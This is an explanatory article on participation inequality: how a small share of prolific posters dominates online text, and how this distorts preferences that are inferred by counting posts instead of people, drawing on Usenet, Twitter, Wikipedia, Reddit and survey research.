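# Prolific posters and the preferences inferred from user-generated text

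## What it means to infer preferences from what people post

Online forums, wikis and social media hold a huge public record of what people like, want and complain about. Companies, researchers and AI developers analyze that record with software to estimate what people prefer. But a small share of users writes most of it, so an estimate that weights every post equally may describe the tastes of the most prolific users rather than those of everyone else.

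Suppose a town of 20,000 adults has to choose between a new tram line and more buses. A survey costs money, so the council has a program read the town's online forum instead. The forum's 1,000 members wrote 10,000 posts about the choice over a year. One hundred of them wrote 8,000 of the posts, and the other 900 wrote the rest. The numbers in the table are fictional and based on two assumptions: each post states what its author really prefers, and within each group the tram's supporters post as often as its opponents.

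| Group | People | Posts | Share who prefer the tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest tenth of members | 100 | 8,000 | 70% |
| Other members who post | 400 | 2,000 | 40% |
| Members who never post | 500 | 0 | 30% |
| Adults who are not on the forum | 19,000 | 0 | 52% |

The tram wins with 64% if the program counts posts (5,600 from the busiest members and 800 from the rest), but loses with 46% if it counts the people who posted (230 out of 500). A poll of all 1,000 members would have put support for the tram at 38%, and a poll of the whole town at 51%. The post count gives the right winner here only because two errors run in opposite directions, which nobody could discover from the posts alone. The forum's busiest members favor the tram more than other members do, while the forum as a whole favors it less than the town does.

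*Participation inequality* is the pattern in which a small share of a site's users produces most of its content. A *prolific poster* is a user in the top share by number of posts. The term needs a stated cut-off, which in the tram case is the top 10% of members. A *lurker* reads but posts nothing, or almost nothing, in the period observed, so some lurkers would count as posters over a longer period. The *target population* is the people whose preferences the builders want the system to learn, in this case the 20,000 adults. A *learned preference* is a model's estimate, drawn from data, of what people favour. It can be a score, a ranking, or a disposition in the model's output, as when a chatbot describes trams more warmly than buses.

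### Counting posts and counting people

The 64% and the 46% come from the same posts. Under *volume weighting* every post (or every word) counts equally, so an author's influence grows with output. Under *author weighting* every author counts equally, whatever the number of posts. In symbols, let author i write nᵢ posts, of which a share yᵢ favours the tram, and let m be the number of authors. Then:

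- volume-weighted share = Σ nᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ
- author-weighted share = Σ yᵢ ÷ m

Someone with 80 posts counts 80 times as much as someone with one post under volume weighting, and the same under author weighting. The two methods give the same share if everyone posts equally often, or if how much people post is unrelated to what they prefer. A program that averages over posts without accounting for who wrote them uses volume weighting, even if nobody chose it.

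*The Dynamics of Mass Interaction* (Whittaker, Terveen and colleagues, 1998) analysed over 2.15 million messages that 659,450 people posted in six months to 500 newsgroups on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups older than the web. In *Participation Inequality* (2006), the web-usability consultant Jakob Nielsen used these data to compare frequent and infrequent posters. A message picked at random was as likely to come from one of 19,000 frequent posters as from one of 580,000 infrequent ones. The remaining 60,000 or so presumably posted at rates in between. Weighting people's views by how much they post therefore gives a frequent poster about thirty times the influence of an infrequent one. Nielsen thought this was a "highly unfair" way to find out how a community feels. He also thought it was misleading, because the two groups probably differ in more than how often they post.

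### From people to a learned preference

Several steps separate the townspeople's preferences from the program's answer. Some of the townspeople post, and those who do write very different amounts. Their posts express their preferences with varying faithfulness, and a model then turns the posts into a learned preference. A distortion at one step carries through to the steps after it. If the posts overstate how much the townspeople love trams, a model that interprets posts more accurately will reproduce the overstatement more closely rather than correct it.

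The builders decide who belongs to the target population, and the same posts can be good evidence about one population and poor evidence about another. A forum moderator who wants to know what active members think of a new posting rule could reasonably count each poster once. Counting each poster once is not enough for the council, because 19,500 of the town's 20,000 adults wrote nothing.

People drop out, or get miscounted, in three places.

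Most of the town's adults, 19,000 of them, are not on the forum and so do not appear in the data. There is no reason to expect them to resemble the members, since joining takes some spare time and at least a mild interest in debating transport.

Half of the people on the forum, 500 in all, never post. The site's owner may know that they exist, and perhaps which pages they open, but their views don't appear in the posts. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a preprint about political content on social media, describes the same problem. A small, very active minority produces most of the political content and the majority mostly reads, so the posts are a poor guide to what the majority thinks. The preprint calls this gap between producing and consuming "a consistent finding across time, platforms, and cultural contexts". Its warning applies to ordinary readers as well as researchers. Someone who spends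 an evening scrolling through the tram threads roughly weights each view by how often it is posted, and comes away thinking that the whole town is very keen on trams.

The 400 members who posted less than the other 100 make up 80% of the posters but wrote only 20% of the posts. Their views are in the data, and a program can count them properly as long as each post is labeled with its author's name. This loss is therefore the easiest to repair. It is also the only one that author weighting repairs directly, because reweighting existing posts cannot supply the views of people who wrote none.

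### The 90-9-1 rule

Nielsen credits the first thorough study of participation inequality to Will Hill, his colleague in the early 1990s at Bell Communications Research, an American telephone laboratory. Hill also coined the term. *Community is Dead; Long Live Mega-Collaboration* (Nielsen, 1997) contains an early use of it in print, from after Hill had moved to AT&T's laboratories.

In 1997 Nielsen mostly complained about quality. He thought that people with nothing better to do than post all day rarely had the most insight, and he wanted sites to edit and filter what they wrote. By 2006 he was also worried about representation, arguing that companies that look to web postings for customer feedback and diners who pick restaurants from online reviews both hear from an unrepresentative sample.

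He also set out the 90-9-1 rule in the 2006 column. According to the rule, 90% of users in most online communities are lurkers, 9% contribute from time to time, and 1% make most of the contributions.

Nielsen presented this as a rule of thumb, writing that participation "more or less" follows the pattern. He thought that blogs and Wikipedia were even more lopsided, and he wondered whether good design could get a site to 80-16-4. Some of the column's arithmetic is rough. For Wikipedia, he divided the number of active contributors by the number of visitors from the United States alone. The rule is also vague about how much the top 1% writes ("most" in one place, "almost all" in another), and it doesn't cover what they think. Nielsen asserts that they "almost certainly differ" from the silent majority, which is a reasonable guess but needs its own evidence.

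Percentages like these are easy to misread because they depend on who is in the denominator. The 100 busiest people on the tram forum are 10% of its members but 20% of those who posted. The 90-9-1 rule covers all users, including lurkers, whereas Whittaker and colleagues worked from messages and so could count only posters. Comparing a percentage of all users with a percentage of posters can make two similar sites look quite different. The rule also describes sites rather than individuals, since someone who never posts on one forum may post constantly on another.

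Nielsen thought a site could reduce participation inequality somewhat but not eliminate it. He suggested, among other things, letting people contribute as a side effect of what they were already doing. Amazon does this when it uses purchases to list what buyers of a book also bought, so customers reveal their tastes without writing anything. Hill called such traces *read wear*, by analogy with a cookbook that falls open at the recipe its owner makes most. Purchases and clicks are also evidence of preference, and they cover many people who never post. But they don't include the reasons that posts often give.

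### Why anyone uses posts, and what a post is evidence of

Posts are abundant, cheap to collect and unprompted. *Building Task-Specific Interfaces to High Volume Conversational Data* (Terveen, Hill and colleagues, 1997) described an early system that used these advantages. Phoaks (People Helping One Another Know Stuff) went through about 100,000 Usenet messages a day, in more than 1,500 newsgroups, and picked out the web pages that posters recommended. The posters did no extra work, since they would have written the messages anyway, and no questionnaire's wording could influence what they wrote.

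In designing Phoaks, Terveen and colleagues assumed, among other things, that participation would be unequal, because only a minority of people take the trouble to judge something and tell others about it. They therefore built it for two separate roles, a few people who recommend and many who use the recommendations. They thought systems that need everybody to rate things were unrealistic.

Phoaks also counted people, ranking each page by the number of distinct posters who had recommended it. Someone who posted the same link fifty times counted once, provided the system could tell that the posts came from the same person, which was hard when people posted from several addresses. This is author weighting applied to each page separately, so someone who recommended fifty different pages still had fifty votes.

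The team checked the rankings for 313 newsgroups against the groups' lists of frequently asked questions, in which an expert on the topic points readers to good material. Of the pages that Phoaks ranked first, 29% appeared in the expert's list, compared with 22% of those it ranked second and 19% of those it ranked third. Terveen and colleagues concluded that the number of recommenders is consistent with human judgments of quality, which seems fair. But an expert's list doesn't measure what the newsgroup's members prefer. The comparison also didn't include a ranking by number of mentions, so it doesn't show whether counting people worked better than counting posts.

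Even if every user posted exactly once, a post would still be only indirect evidence of what its author prefers. Hill and Terveen (1996), in *Using Frequency-of-Mention in Public Conversations for Social Filtering*, found that about 23% of Usenet messages mentioned a web resource. Only 19% of those mentions were recommendations, so a program that counted every mention as a vote in favour would have been wrong about four times out of five. Many of the other mentions just gave the address of a home page.

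Phoaks dealt with this by applying rules to the text around each link. In a test on 526 links, human judges agreed with 88% of the rules' recommendation labels, and the rules caught 87% of the links that the judges considered recommendations. That is good for 1997, but occasional mistakes were serious. One person who wrote a message condemning a hate group's web page was understandably upset to find that Phoaks listed him as a "recommender" of it. The team replaced the word with neutral ones such as "post", and added help text explaining that posting a link doesn't always mean endorsing it.

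A program can read a post correctly and still misjudge the preference behind it. People write when prompted, often by a grievance, and with an audience in mind. They may also be competing. Terveen and colleagues dropped phrases like "top 10" from the Phoaks pages after users objected that people might compete for a place by posting lots of links or getting their friends to do so. The tram enthusiast with 80 posts may care about trams far more than his neighbours do, or he may just have more free time, and the number of posts doesn't show which. Silence is even harder to interpret. If a post in favour of buses gets no replies, every reader may have agreed with it, or nobody may have cared enough to reply.

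## How unequal posting is and what causes it

On the fictional tram forum, the busiest tenth of members wrote 80% of the posts. The Pew Research Center found the same split among American adults on Twitter in 2018. Other sites are about as unequal, though exact comparisons are difficult because researchers have counted different people over different periods.

Wojcik and Hughes (2019), in *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, matched 2,791 adults from a Pew survey with their Twitter accounts. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* contains a later count based on 917 public accounts. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015), in *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, used data from Facebook, an earlier set of tweets, Amazon's film reviews and Wikipedia. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*,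 used data from Reddit, a site divided into forums called subreddits.

| Site and period | People counted | Top group | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late 2018 | US adults with an account | 10% | 80% of tweets |
| Twitter, June to September 2021 | US adults with a public account | 25% | 97% of tweets, including retweets and replies |
| Twitter, March to May 2009 | Users who tweeted at least once | 2.4% | 50% of tweets |
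| Facebook (New Orleans), three years to 2008 | Users who posted at least once | 7% | 50% of wall posts |
| Amazon film reviews, 1997 to 2012 | Reviewers | 4% | 50% of reviews |
| Wikipedia, figures from about 2014 | Registered editors | 0.05% | 33% of edits |
| Reddit, a month in 2021 | Users who commented that month | 20% | 84% of comments |

The 80% figure covers the top tenth of Twitter users and the 97% figure covers the top quarter, so the increase doesn't mean that Twitter became more unequal. In 2018 the median user posted twice a month, and the median member of the top tenth posted 138 times. In 2021 the median member of the top quarter posted 65 times a month, while the median member of the other three quarters posted nothing. On Reddit, about half of the people who commented in a given month left exactly one comment. Writing is even more concentrated on Wikipedia, where a count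 cited by Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found that 2,005 people had created half of the nearly 4.5 million English articles, an average of about 1,100 each.

Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper studied Amazon's film reviews, which readers can mark as helpful, and concluded that quality doesn't depend strongly on quantity. Two thirds of reviewers had written at least one review that somebody found helpful. However, 2.5% of reviewers wrote half of the helpful reviews, while 4% wrote half of all reviews. These percentages would have been about the same if prolific and occasional reviewers had been equally likely to write a helpful review, so the prolific ones apparently did somewhat better. But a single reader's vote was enough to make a review count as helpful, and prolific reviewers may simply have had more readers. Even if prolific reviewers do write better reviews, weighting by volume could still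 misrepresent most people's preferences, because someone can write superb reviews of films that hardly anybody else likes.

### Top shares, Gini coefficients and rank plots

The percentages in the table are top shares. A top share is easy to understand, but it depends on an arbitrary cut-off and doesn't show how unequal posting is within the top group or below it.

The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes, summarises the whole distribution of posts across users in one number. It is based on the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all posts written by the least active fraction of users as that fraction rises from 0 to 1. If everyone posted equally, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between that diagonal and the actual curve, so it is 0 when everyone posts equally and approaches 1 when one person writes everything.

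Assuming that people within each group post equally often, the tram forum's Gini coefficient is 0.6 among the 500 members who posted, 0.8 among all 1,000 members, and 0.99 among all 20,000 adults in the town. If a share s of users posts nothing and the Gini coefficient of the rest is G, the coefficient for everyone is s + (1 − s)G. A Gini coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes people who post nothing.

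Machado and colleagues measured how unequal commenting was in each subreddit, counting only people who commented, and found that inequality rises with the subreddit's size. In smaller subreddits it might take 40% of the commenters to produce 60% of the comments, while in larger ones 20% or fewer often produced that share. Larger subreddits also had more comments per person. The number of comments in a month was roughly U + 0.33 × U^1.27, where U is the number of people who commented. By this formula, a subreddit with 100 commenters gets about two comments from each of them, and one with 100,000 gets about eight. A small core writes much of the extra.

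A large subreddit is more likely than a small one to include a few extremely active users, so large subreddits could look more unequal by chance alone. To check this, Machado and colleagues ran simulations that assigned users or comment counts to subreddits at random while keeping realistic sizes. Most of the difference between small and large subreddits disappeared in the simulations, so chance doesn't explain the real pattern. The increase in inequality did level off in the very largest subreddits.

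Posting can be highly unequal among AI agents as well as human users. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.839 for posting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is higher than the Gini coefficient for income in practically every country.

A rank-frequency plot shows the whole distribution. Researchers rank users from most to least prolific and plot the number of posts against rank, with both axes logarithmic. An equivalent plot shows the share of users who posted at least x times, for each x. *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024) includes one for Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter, on 4 March 2024. Its points lie close to a straight line with a slope of −1.53. Users active that day wrote about three posts on average, but a few wrote several hundred.

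### Does posting follow a power law?

A straight line on such a plot is the mark of a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. The share of users who post at least x times is proportional to x^(−a), where a is the steepness of the line. The smaller a is, the more the biggest posters dominate. A user whose rank puts them at the top fraction q of all users has a number of posts proportional to q^(−1/a). When a is above 1, adding these up from the top gives a simple formula:

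- share of posts written by the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)

If 10% of users wrote 80% of the tweets, as in the 2018 Twitter figures, then 0.1^(1 − 1/a) = 0.8. Taking logarithms, 1 − 1/a = log 0.8 ÷ log 0.1, or about 0.097, so a is about 1.11. Each tenfold narrowing of the group multiplies its share by 0.8, so the top 1% would have written about 64% of the tweets and the top 0.1% about 51%. With Bluesky's slope of 1.53, the top 10% of one day's posters would have written only about 45% of that day's posts.

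These are extrapolations, and there are reasons to doubt them. Under a Pareto distribution with a = 1.11, the median member of the top tenth would post 8 times as often as the median user. Wojcik and Hughes found a ratio of 69 (138 to 2). Early figures for Wikipedia also fit badly. In 2006 remarks quoted by InformIT, co-founder Jimmy Wales said that by his count 2% of users had made 73.4% of the edits and 0.7% had made half. Under a Pareto distribution fitted to the 2% figure, the top 0.7% would have made 68% of the edits.

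*Participation in wiki communities*, an article in PeerJ Computer Science, tested the power law much more thoroughly. It covers all 6,676 wikis with at least 100 registered contributors on Fandom, which hosts wikis on subjects from Star Wars to proteins. After removing known bots and anonymous edits, the researchers fitted a power law to each wiki's data and generated 100 artificial data sets from it. They then compared how far the real and artificial data strayed from the fitted curve. By this test, a power law was plausible for 83% of the wikis.

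Passing the test means only that the power law isn't clearly wrong. Another distribution may fit better, so the researchers compared five candidates in pairs on each wiki, using everyone with at least ten edits. They judged one a better fit than another only when the difference was too large to put down to chance.

| Distribution | Wikis where it beat all four others | Wikis where it lost to at least one |
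|---|---|---|
| Truncated power law | 596 | 177 |
| Log-normal | 41 | 1,159 |
| Stretched exponential | 2 | 1,492 |
| Power law | 0 | 2,816 |
| Exponential | 0 | 6,578 |

The exponential distribution failed to fit nearly all the wikis because it predicts almost no very prolific people. The plain power law predicts too many of them, and it was not the best fit for any wiki. A truncated power law multiplies the power law by e^(−λx), where x is a person's number of edits. This term barely changes the curve when x is small but shrinks it drastically when x is large. If λ were 0.001, the term would be 0.90 at 100 edits, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000.

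In about 90% of the wikis, no single distribution fit better than all the others, so the evidence against the plain power law is much stronger than the evidence for the truncated one in particular. The researchers are also rightly cautious about whether the result holds outside Fandom.

The choice among the middle candidates matters a lot for the extreme tail but little for everyday purposes, since all of them describe a site where a few people do most of the work. Under a plain power law, a large enough site will have a handful of people who each outweigh thousands of others, and a volume-weighted estimate of what users prefer could depend on them. Under a truncated power law, each person's output is limited (nobody can edit for more than 24 hours a day), and a broader core of very active people accounts for more of the total. Anyone who uses the Pareto formula to estimate how much the top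 0.1% wrote will probably overestimate it. The error may be smaller on the biggest wikis, where λ tended to be smaller and the curve therefore followed a plain power law over a wider range.

### Time windows, lurkers and reposts

How unequal posting appears depends heavily on how long researchers watch a site. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found that 5.8% of the people who tweeted in one week of May 2009 wrote half of that week's tweets. Over three weeks the figure was 4.0%, and over three months it was 2.4%. The share fell because the number of people who had tweeted at all tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, while the group writing half the tweets grew only from about 232,000 to 294,000. A longer window catches more of the people who tweet once in a while.

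The most prolific posters were also largely the same people throughout. 83% of the first week's top group were also in the top group for the full three weeks. On Facebook, 72% of the first year's top group remained in it when the window grew to three years. A system trained on several years of posts therefore learns from many of the same prolific posters the whole time.

Totals over a site's whole life may also make editing look more unequal than it was in each year, as *Participation in wiki communities* acknowledges for its own data. An editor who stayed for ten years will have far more edits than one who stayed for a month, even if both edited at the same pace.

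Counting lurkers changes the percentages even more. The 294,000 people who wrote half of the tweets in spring 2009 were 2.4% of those who tweeted, but only 0.7% of Twitter's 42 million users. *Who Contributes to the Knowledge Sharing Economy?* (Ramachandran and Chaintreau, 2015) counted everyone whom a link had reached. Among Twitter users who sent or received links to CNN's website in one month of 2009, 0.1% wrote half of the tweets that contained such links, and about 99% wrote none. Machado and colleagues had no data on Reddit's silent readers, who would make the site look even more unequal.

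Counting reposts overstates how much people write, because reposting takes no writing. Of the tweets that Pew Research Center counted for the top quarter of users in 2021, 49% were retweets, 33% replies and 14% original tweets. A user with that mix and the group's median output of 65 tweets a month would have written about nine original tweets a month. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) describes a collection of over 1 billion posts and nearly 1 billion reposts, so counting reposts as writing would almost double the apparent amount of writing.

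Leaving reposts out doesn't necessarily make a site look more equal. In the CNN data, 0.1% of the audience posted 60% of the tweets that brought a link to Twitter for the first time, compared with half of all tweets with such links. Whether to include reposts depends on how they will be used. Someone who reposts an argument for the tram has probably shown a preference, although, as with links on Usenet, passing something on isn't always an endorsement. But a program that treats each repost as new text counts the original author's wording again each time.

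### Why some people post so much

Automation explains some of the most extreme cases. Machado and colleagues found Reddit accounts that posted around 10 million comments a month, or about four every second. On Twitter, 25% of the most prolific tenth of users told Pew that they had let automated tools post for them, compared with 15% of other users. But most users in both groups had not, so most of the inequality must have another explanation.

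Several models are cumulative, meaning that past posting makes further posting more likely. *Feedback loops of attention in peer production* (2009) reports this pattern on YouTube and Digg, a site for sharing links. The more contributions people had made, the less likely they were to stop after the latest one.

Posts per person can follow a power law simply because people become less likely to quit as they post more. Suppose that someone who has made n posts stops for good with probability c/n. If c is 1, the chance of stopping is 10% after 10 posts and 1% after 100. The chance of getting from 10 posts to 100 is then (1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/11) × … × (1 − 1/99) = 9/99, or about 9%. The chance of getting from 100 to 1,000 is about 10%. Each tenfold increase in posts reduces the number of people remaining by nearly the same factor, as in a power law, and c corresponds to the Pareto exponent a.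 If posting takes more effort, people are more likely to quit after each post, so c is larger and the biggest contributors account for a smaller share of the site's posts.

*Aggregate Characterization of User Behavior in Twitter* (2014) adjusts this rule to fit the total number of tweets each person writes over their time on the site. The chance of quitting is proportional to 1/n^(1 − β) instead of 1/n. When β is above 0, the chance falls more slowly as tweets accumulate, so fewer people reach enormous totals. The result is a Weibull distribution, which has a thinner tail than a power law. This agrees with what the wiki researchers found.

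A falling chance of quitting doesn't prove that posting is habit-forming, however. Suppose that half of a site's new members have a 50% chance of quitting after each post, the other half have a 1% chance, and these chances never change. About a quarter of the members quit after the first post, but only about 1% of those remaining quit after the tenth, because nearly all of them are from the persistent half. The site's statistics would look as if posting had made people keener to post. The difference matters for inferring preferences because persistent posters may have had unusual tastes before they started posting.

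Experiments can separate the two explanations better than counts can. Srinivasan (2023) found that people whose posts had gone viral more than doubled their rate of posting for a month. He also ran an experiment on Reddit in which bots added AI-written comments to randomly chosen posts. The comments led people to post more, although the effect depended on the comments' quality, and the first bit of attention mattered much more than later bits. So attention causes posting, at least for a while. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* describes a similar experiment on Twitter, in which some users' posts got extra exposure. Users' responses varied widely, so the average effect may poorly predict how any particular person responds.

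Attention and posting probably reinforce each other, because someone with an audience has more reason to post and posting often helps attract one. In the 2009 data that Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper analysed, people in the top group averaged about 1,700 followers, compared with about 80 for other people who tweeted.

Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *The production and consumption of social media*, explain how people with no special talent get an audience through what they call attention bartering. In their model, people enjoy reading good posts and having readers, but their time for reading is limited. Suppose Alice and Bob both write posts that are not quite worth reading. Neither would follow the other for the posts alone, so each agrees to follow if the other follows back.

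In the simplest version of the model, Alice agrees to trade follows with Bob if A′(m) > c − θ, where A′(m) is the value to her of one more follower when she has m, c is the cost of keeping up the relationship, and θ is the value of reading Bob, which is negative. An extra follower is worth less to people who already have many, so popular people are choosier. The model produces three kinds of user. Stars, whose posts everyone wants to read, don't need to barter. Below them, people of similar appeal form clubs whose members all follow one another. At the bottom there may be lurkers, whom nobody wants to barter with. In one numerical example, 80% of users would lurk if bartering were impossible, but all of them join one of seven clubs when it is allowed.

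Filippas and colleagues compared the model with data on 55,966 accounts from a community of Twitter users interested in economics. As the model predicts, the number of people a user follows rises with the user's appeal, then drops sharply among the most appealing users, who don't need to follow anyone back. After controlling for factors such as shared followers, the odds that one user followed another were about 70 times higher if the other already followed them. Friendships or common interests that the researchers couldn't observe could explain part of this difference. But in a separate survey of 496 Twitter users, 57% agreed that they were more likely to follow people who followed them, and 65% said the same about engaging with people's tweets.

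Attention bartering is a convincing explanation of why so many people post at all, but it is less useful for explaining why some of them post 138 times a month. The model assumes that people with followers produce content, and leaves out their decision about how much to write. The data show who follows whom, and the researchers dropped accounts with fewer than 50 tweets, which left few real lurkers to study. Bartering might well encourage heavy posting, since someone who wants replies from forty people has to keep replying to them, but that would need separate evidence.

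In Ramachandran and Chaintreau's model, people specialise even if they start out identical. The model treats news as a public good, so one person's find also benefits everyone who follows that person. If a user finds news at rate y, the people the user follows find it at a combined rate z, and each item stays fresh for a time τ, the user's payoff is 1 − e^(−τ(y + z)) minus the cost of searching. The larger z is, the less the user gains from searching. When news goes stale quickly, everybody has to keep looking and the outcome is predictable. When it stays fresh for long, one person's effort serves many others, and in the only stable outcomes some people search a lot and others little or not at all.

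The Twitter data fit this reasonably well. Among the tweets Ramachandran and Chaintreau counted, 0.4% of the audience produced 75% of those linking to The Atlantic, a monthly magazine. For The New York Times, a daily, 0.8% of the audience produced the same share. The same tendency held across 31 news sites, though magazines and newspapers differ in many ways besides how long their articles stay fresh.

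In this model, accidents of timing can decide who does the work. If such accidents alone explained who posts most, prolific posters' tastes would differ from other people's only by chance. Weighting by volume would then make an estimate of people's preferences noisier but wouldn't consistently bias it in one direction.

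## How far prolific posters' views and tastes differ from other people's

Unequal posting distorts a learned preference only if people who post more also tend to hold different views on the matter in question. Suppose a top group makes up a share p of a site's authors and writes a share s of its posts. A share y₁ of this group favours the tram, compared with y₀ of the other authors. If posting is unrelated to preference within each group, then:

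- volume-weighted share − author-weighted share = (s − p) × (y₁ − y₀)

For the tram forum, the formula gives (0.8 − 0.2) × (70 − 40) = 18 points, the gap between the 64% from counting posts and the 46% from counting people.

Prolific posters' views may differ from other people's more on some questions than on others. A forum's most active members might have ordinary opinions about trams but very unusual ones about the forum's rules. Posts alone are a poor way to measure the difference, because people who post once a year reveal little about their views. The best evidence comes from researchers who ask people for their views directly and then count their posts.

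### Surveys linked to Twitter accounts

Wojcik and Hughes surveyed Twitter users from a national survey panel in late 2018. Of the 4,829 panel members they screened, 3,649 used Twitter, and 3,293 of those completed the survey and gave their account name. Excluding people who gave accounts that didn't exist or that belonged to institutions or products left 2,791. The researchers weighted this sample to match a national sample of Twitter users on age, education, party and other characteristics. Because everyone answered the same questions, the researchers didn't have to infer people's views from their tweets and could include people who never tweeted.

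| Share who | Most prolific 10% | Other Twitter users | All US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are Democrats or lean Democratic | 61% | 60% | 52% |
| Say black people are treated less fairly than white people | 64% | 64% | 54% |
| Say immigrants strengthen the country | 70% | 65% | 57% |
| Say women face significant obstacles that men don't | 69% | 62% | 56% |

On these questions, the difference between Twitter users and the general public mattered more than the difference between prolific and less active users. Twitter's less active users were 6 to 10 points away from the general public, and the prolific tenth was at most 7 points further away. Since the prolific tenth wrote 80% of the tweets, the largest distortion from volume weighting under the formula is 0.7 × 7, or about 5 points.

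Even the differences on immigration and the obstacles women face could be due to chance. The margin of error was 3 points for the whole sample, so it would be roughly 9 points for a group a tenth of the size. The near-identical figures for party also don't rule out a real difference of several points. Two other differences were too large to be due to chance. Women made up 65% of the prolific tenth but 48% of other users, and 42% of the prolific tenth said they had tweeted about politics in the past 30 days, compared with 13% of the rest.

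Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* (2020) seems to contradict the finding on party. It used tweets from 3,518 public accounts between November 2019 and September 2020. The most prolific tenth wrote 92% of the tweets, and 69% of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic, while 26% were Republicans or leaned Republican. These users did lean left, as Engadget later said, citing the 69%, but so did Twitter users in general. If about 60% of the others still leaned Democratic, as in 2018, the prolific tenth differed from them by about 9 points.

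Democrats' share of the people in the most active tenth probably understates their share of the tweets. The median Democrat in this group posted 157 tweets a month, and the median Republican 79. Democrats made up 73% of the group's partisans, but if everyone had tweeted at their party's median rate, they would have written 84% of the partisans' tweets. This estimate is rough because medians don't reflect how much the most extreme accounts tweeted.

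In 2021, Pew Research Center again found that high- and low-volume tweeters were fairly similar except in age, with 44% of the high-volume group under 30, compared with 20% of the low-volume group. But "high-volume" meant at least 20 tweets a month over the life of the account, and a third of the sample met that threshold. The comparison could therefore easily miss anything unusual about the top tenth.

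High-volume tweeters were also more likely to say they used Twitter to express their opinions (77%, compared with 29% of other users). More of them had experienced harassment there (24% compared with 11%), yet they were less likely to see the tone of discussion as a major problem. Anyone who relied on tweets to find out whether users wanted a more civil Twitter would therefore have heard mostly from the group that was less concerned about tone.

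### Who posts about politics

A system that learns political preferences uses posts about politics, and the people who write those posts are not exactly the same group as the people who post most. Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) classified about 1.1 million tweets, posted over a year by the public accounts from the 2018 survey. A tweet counted as political if it mentioned national politicians, parties, institutions or political acts such as voting, and only 13% did.

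Prolific political tweeters were users who had tweeted at least 10 times in the year, with at least a quarter of their tweets about national politics. They made up 6% of users but wrote 73% of tweets about national politics and 20% of all tweets. The definition guarantees that politics was a large share of their own tweets, but not that such a small group would write most of the political tweets. Hughes (2019), in *A small group of prolific users*, adds that the median user never tweeted about national politics.

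The choice of topic changed whose tweets were in the data:

| Group | Share of users | Share of all tweets | Share of tweets about national politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 30% | 20% | 4% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 43% | 52% | 23% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 18% | 18% | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 8% | 10% | 33% |
| Strongly disapproved of Donald Trump | 55% | 80% | 72% |
| Strongly approved of him | 15% | 11% | 25% |
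| Approved or disapproved less strongly | 26% | 8% | 3% |

Twitter users aged 65 and over wrote about twice as many tweets per person as users under 30, but about 30 times as many about national politics. The younger users mostly tweeted about other subjects.

The figures on Trump are harder to reconcile with the finding that the prolific tenth barely differed from other users in party. Strong disapprovers were 48% of the general public and 55% of Twitter users, but they wrote 80% of the tweets. Counting every tweet as a vote by its author would overstate strong disapproval among Twitter users by 25 points. Perhaps strong disapproval was much more common in the top tenth even though Democrats weren't. Or perhaps the strong disapprovers in the top tenth tweeted far more than the other people in it, which a comparison of group averages can't detect. The sample included only 2,427 people with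 public accounts, so a few dozen extremely busy ones could have had a large effect on the total.

Among users, strong disapprovers outnumbered strong approvers by 3.7 to 1. They wrote 7.3 times as many tweets overall but only 2.9 times as many political ones, so restricting the data to political tweets brought the ratio closer to the one among users. But the restriction made people with milder opinions more underrepresented. They were about a quarter of users and wrote 3% of the political tweets.

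Party differences also depended on how Pew divided users. Among people who tweeted fewer than five times in the year, 54% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 67% of those who tweeted at least five times and at least twice about national politics. That is a difference of 13 points, but grouping users in the same survey differently gives a difference of one point.

According to Hughes, 55% of prolific political tweeters placed themselves near either end of an 11-point ideological scale, compared with 28% of people who tweeted about other things. Among the prolific political tweeters, 64% also gave the other party a very cold rating, compared with about half of people who tweeted about politics less often.

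Reposts affect the mix of topics too. Engadget reported on a later Pew study in which about a third of tweets were political, though that study may have defined politics more broadly. Among retweets, 44% were political, compared with 8% of original tweets. Leaving out retweets to clean the data would therefore remove a lot of the political content.

### The reversal on X

The political lean of prolific posters can change quickly. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) compared two waves of a national election survey, with 7,449 people interviewed after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 one. When he weighted Twitter (now X) users by how often they said they posted about politics there, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 points in 2020, but Republicans had a modest lead by 2024. The site's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic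 in 2024, as Democrats kept visiting but posted much less.

The 2020 figure agrees well with Pew's, in which Democrats led by 43 points among the most prolific tenth. But the measure is fairly crude. Törnberg relied on people's own reports and gave the five possible answers weights of 20, 10, 5, 2 and 0, so someone who posted about politics fifty times a day got the same weight as someone who did so twice a day. The exact balance is also uncertain because only a minority of Americans use X and fewer post about politics there. Still, these problems can't easily explain a swing of roughly 50 points.

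A fixed correction based on the 2020 tilt would have made the 2024 data worse, because it would have given more weight to Republicans when they were already overrepresented.

Partisan hostility was a more consistent predictor of who posts. Törnberg measured it as the difference between people's ratings of the two parties on a scale from cold to warm. In both 2020 and 2024, on both Facebook and X, people with a larger difference posted about politics more often. Average posting fell between those years, but on X the link with hostility grew stronger.

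*Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) also found that more active users were more likely to hold extreme positions on independence, and that their opinions clustered more tightly around three poles. Some of this tighter clustering may be an artefact of having more data on the busiest users, which makes estimates of their opinions less noisy. The researchers had already dropped the least active users to reduce this noise.

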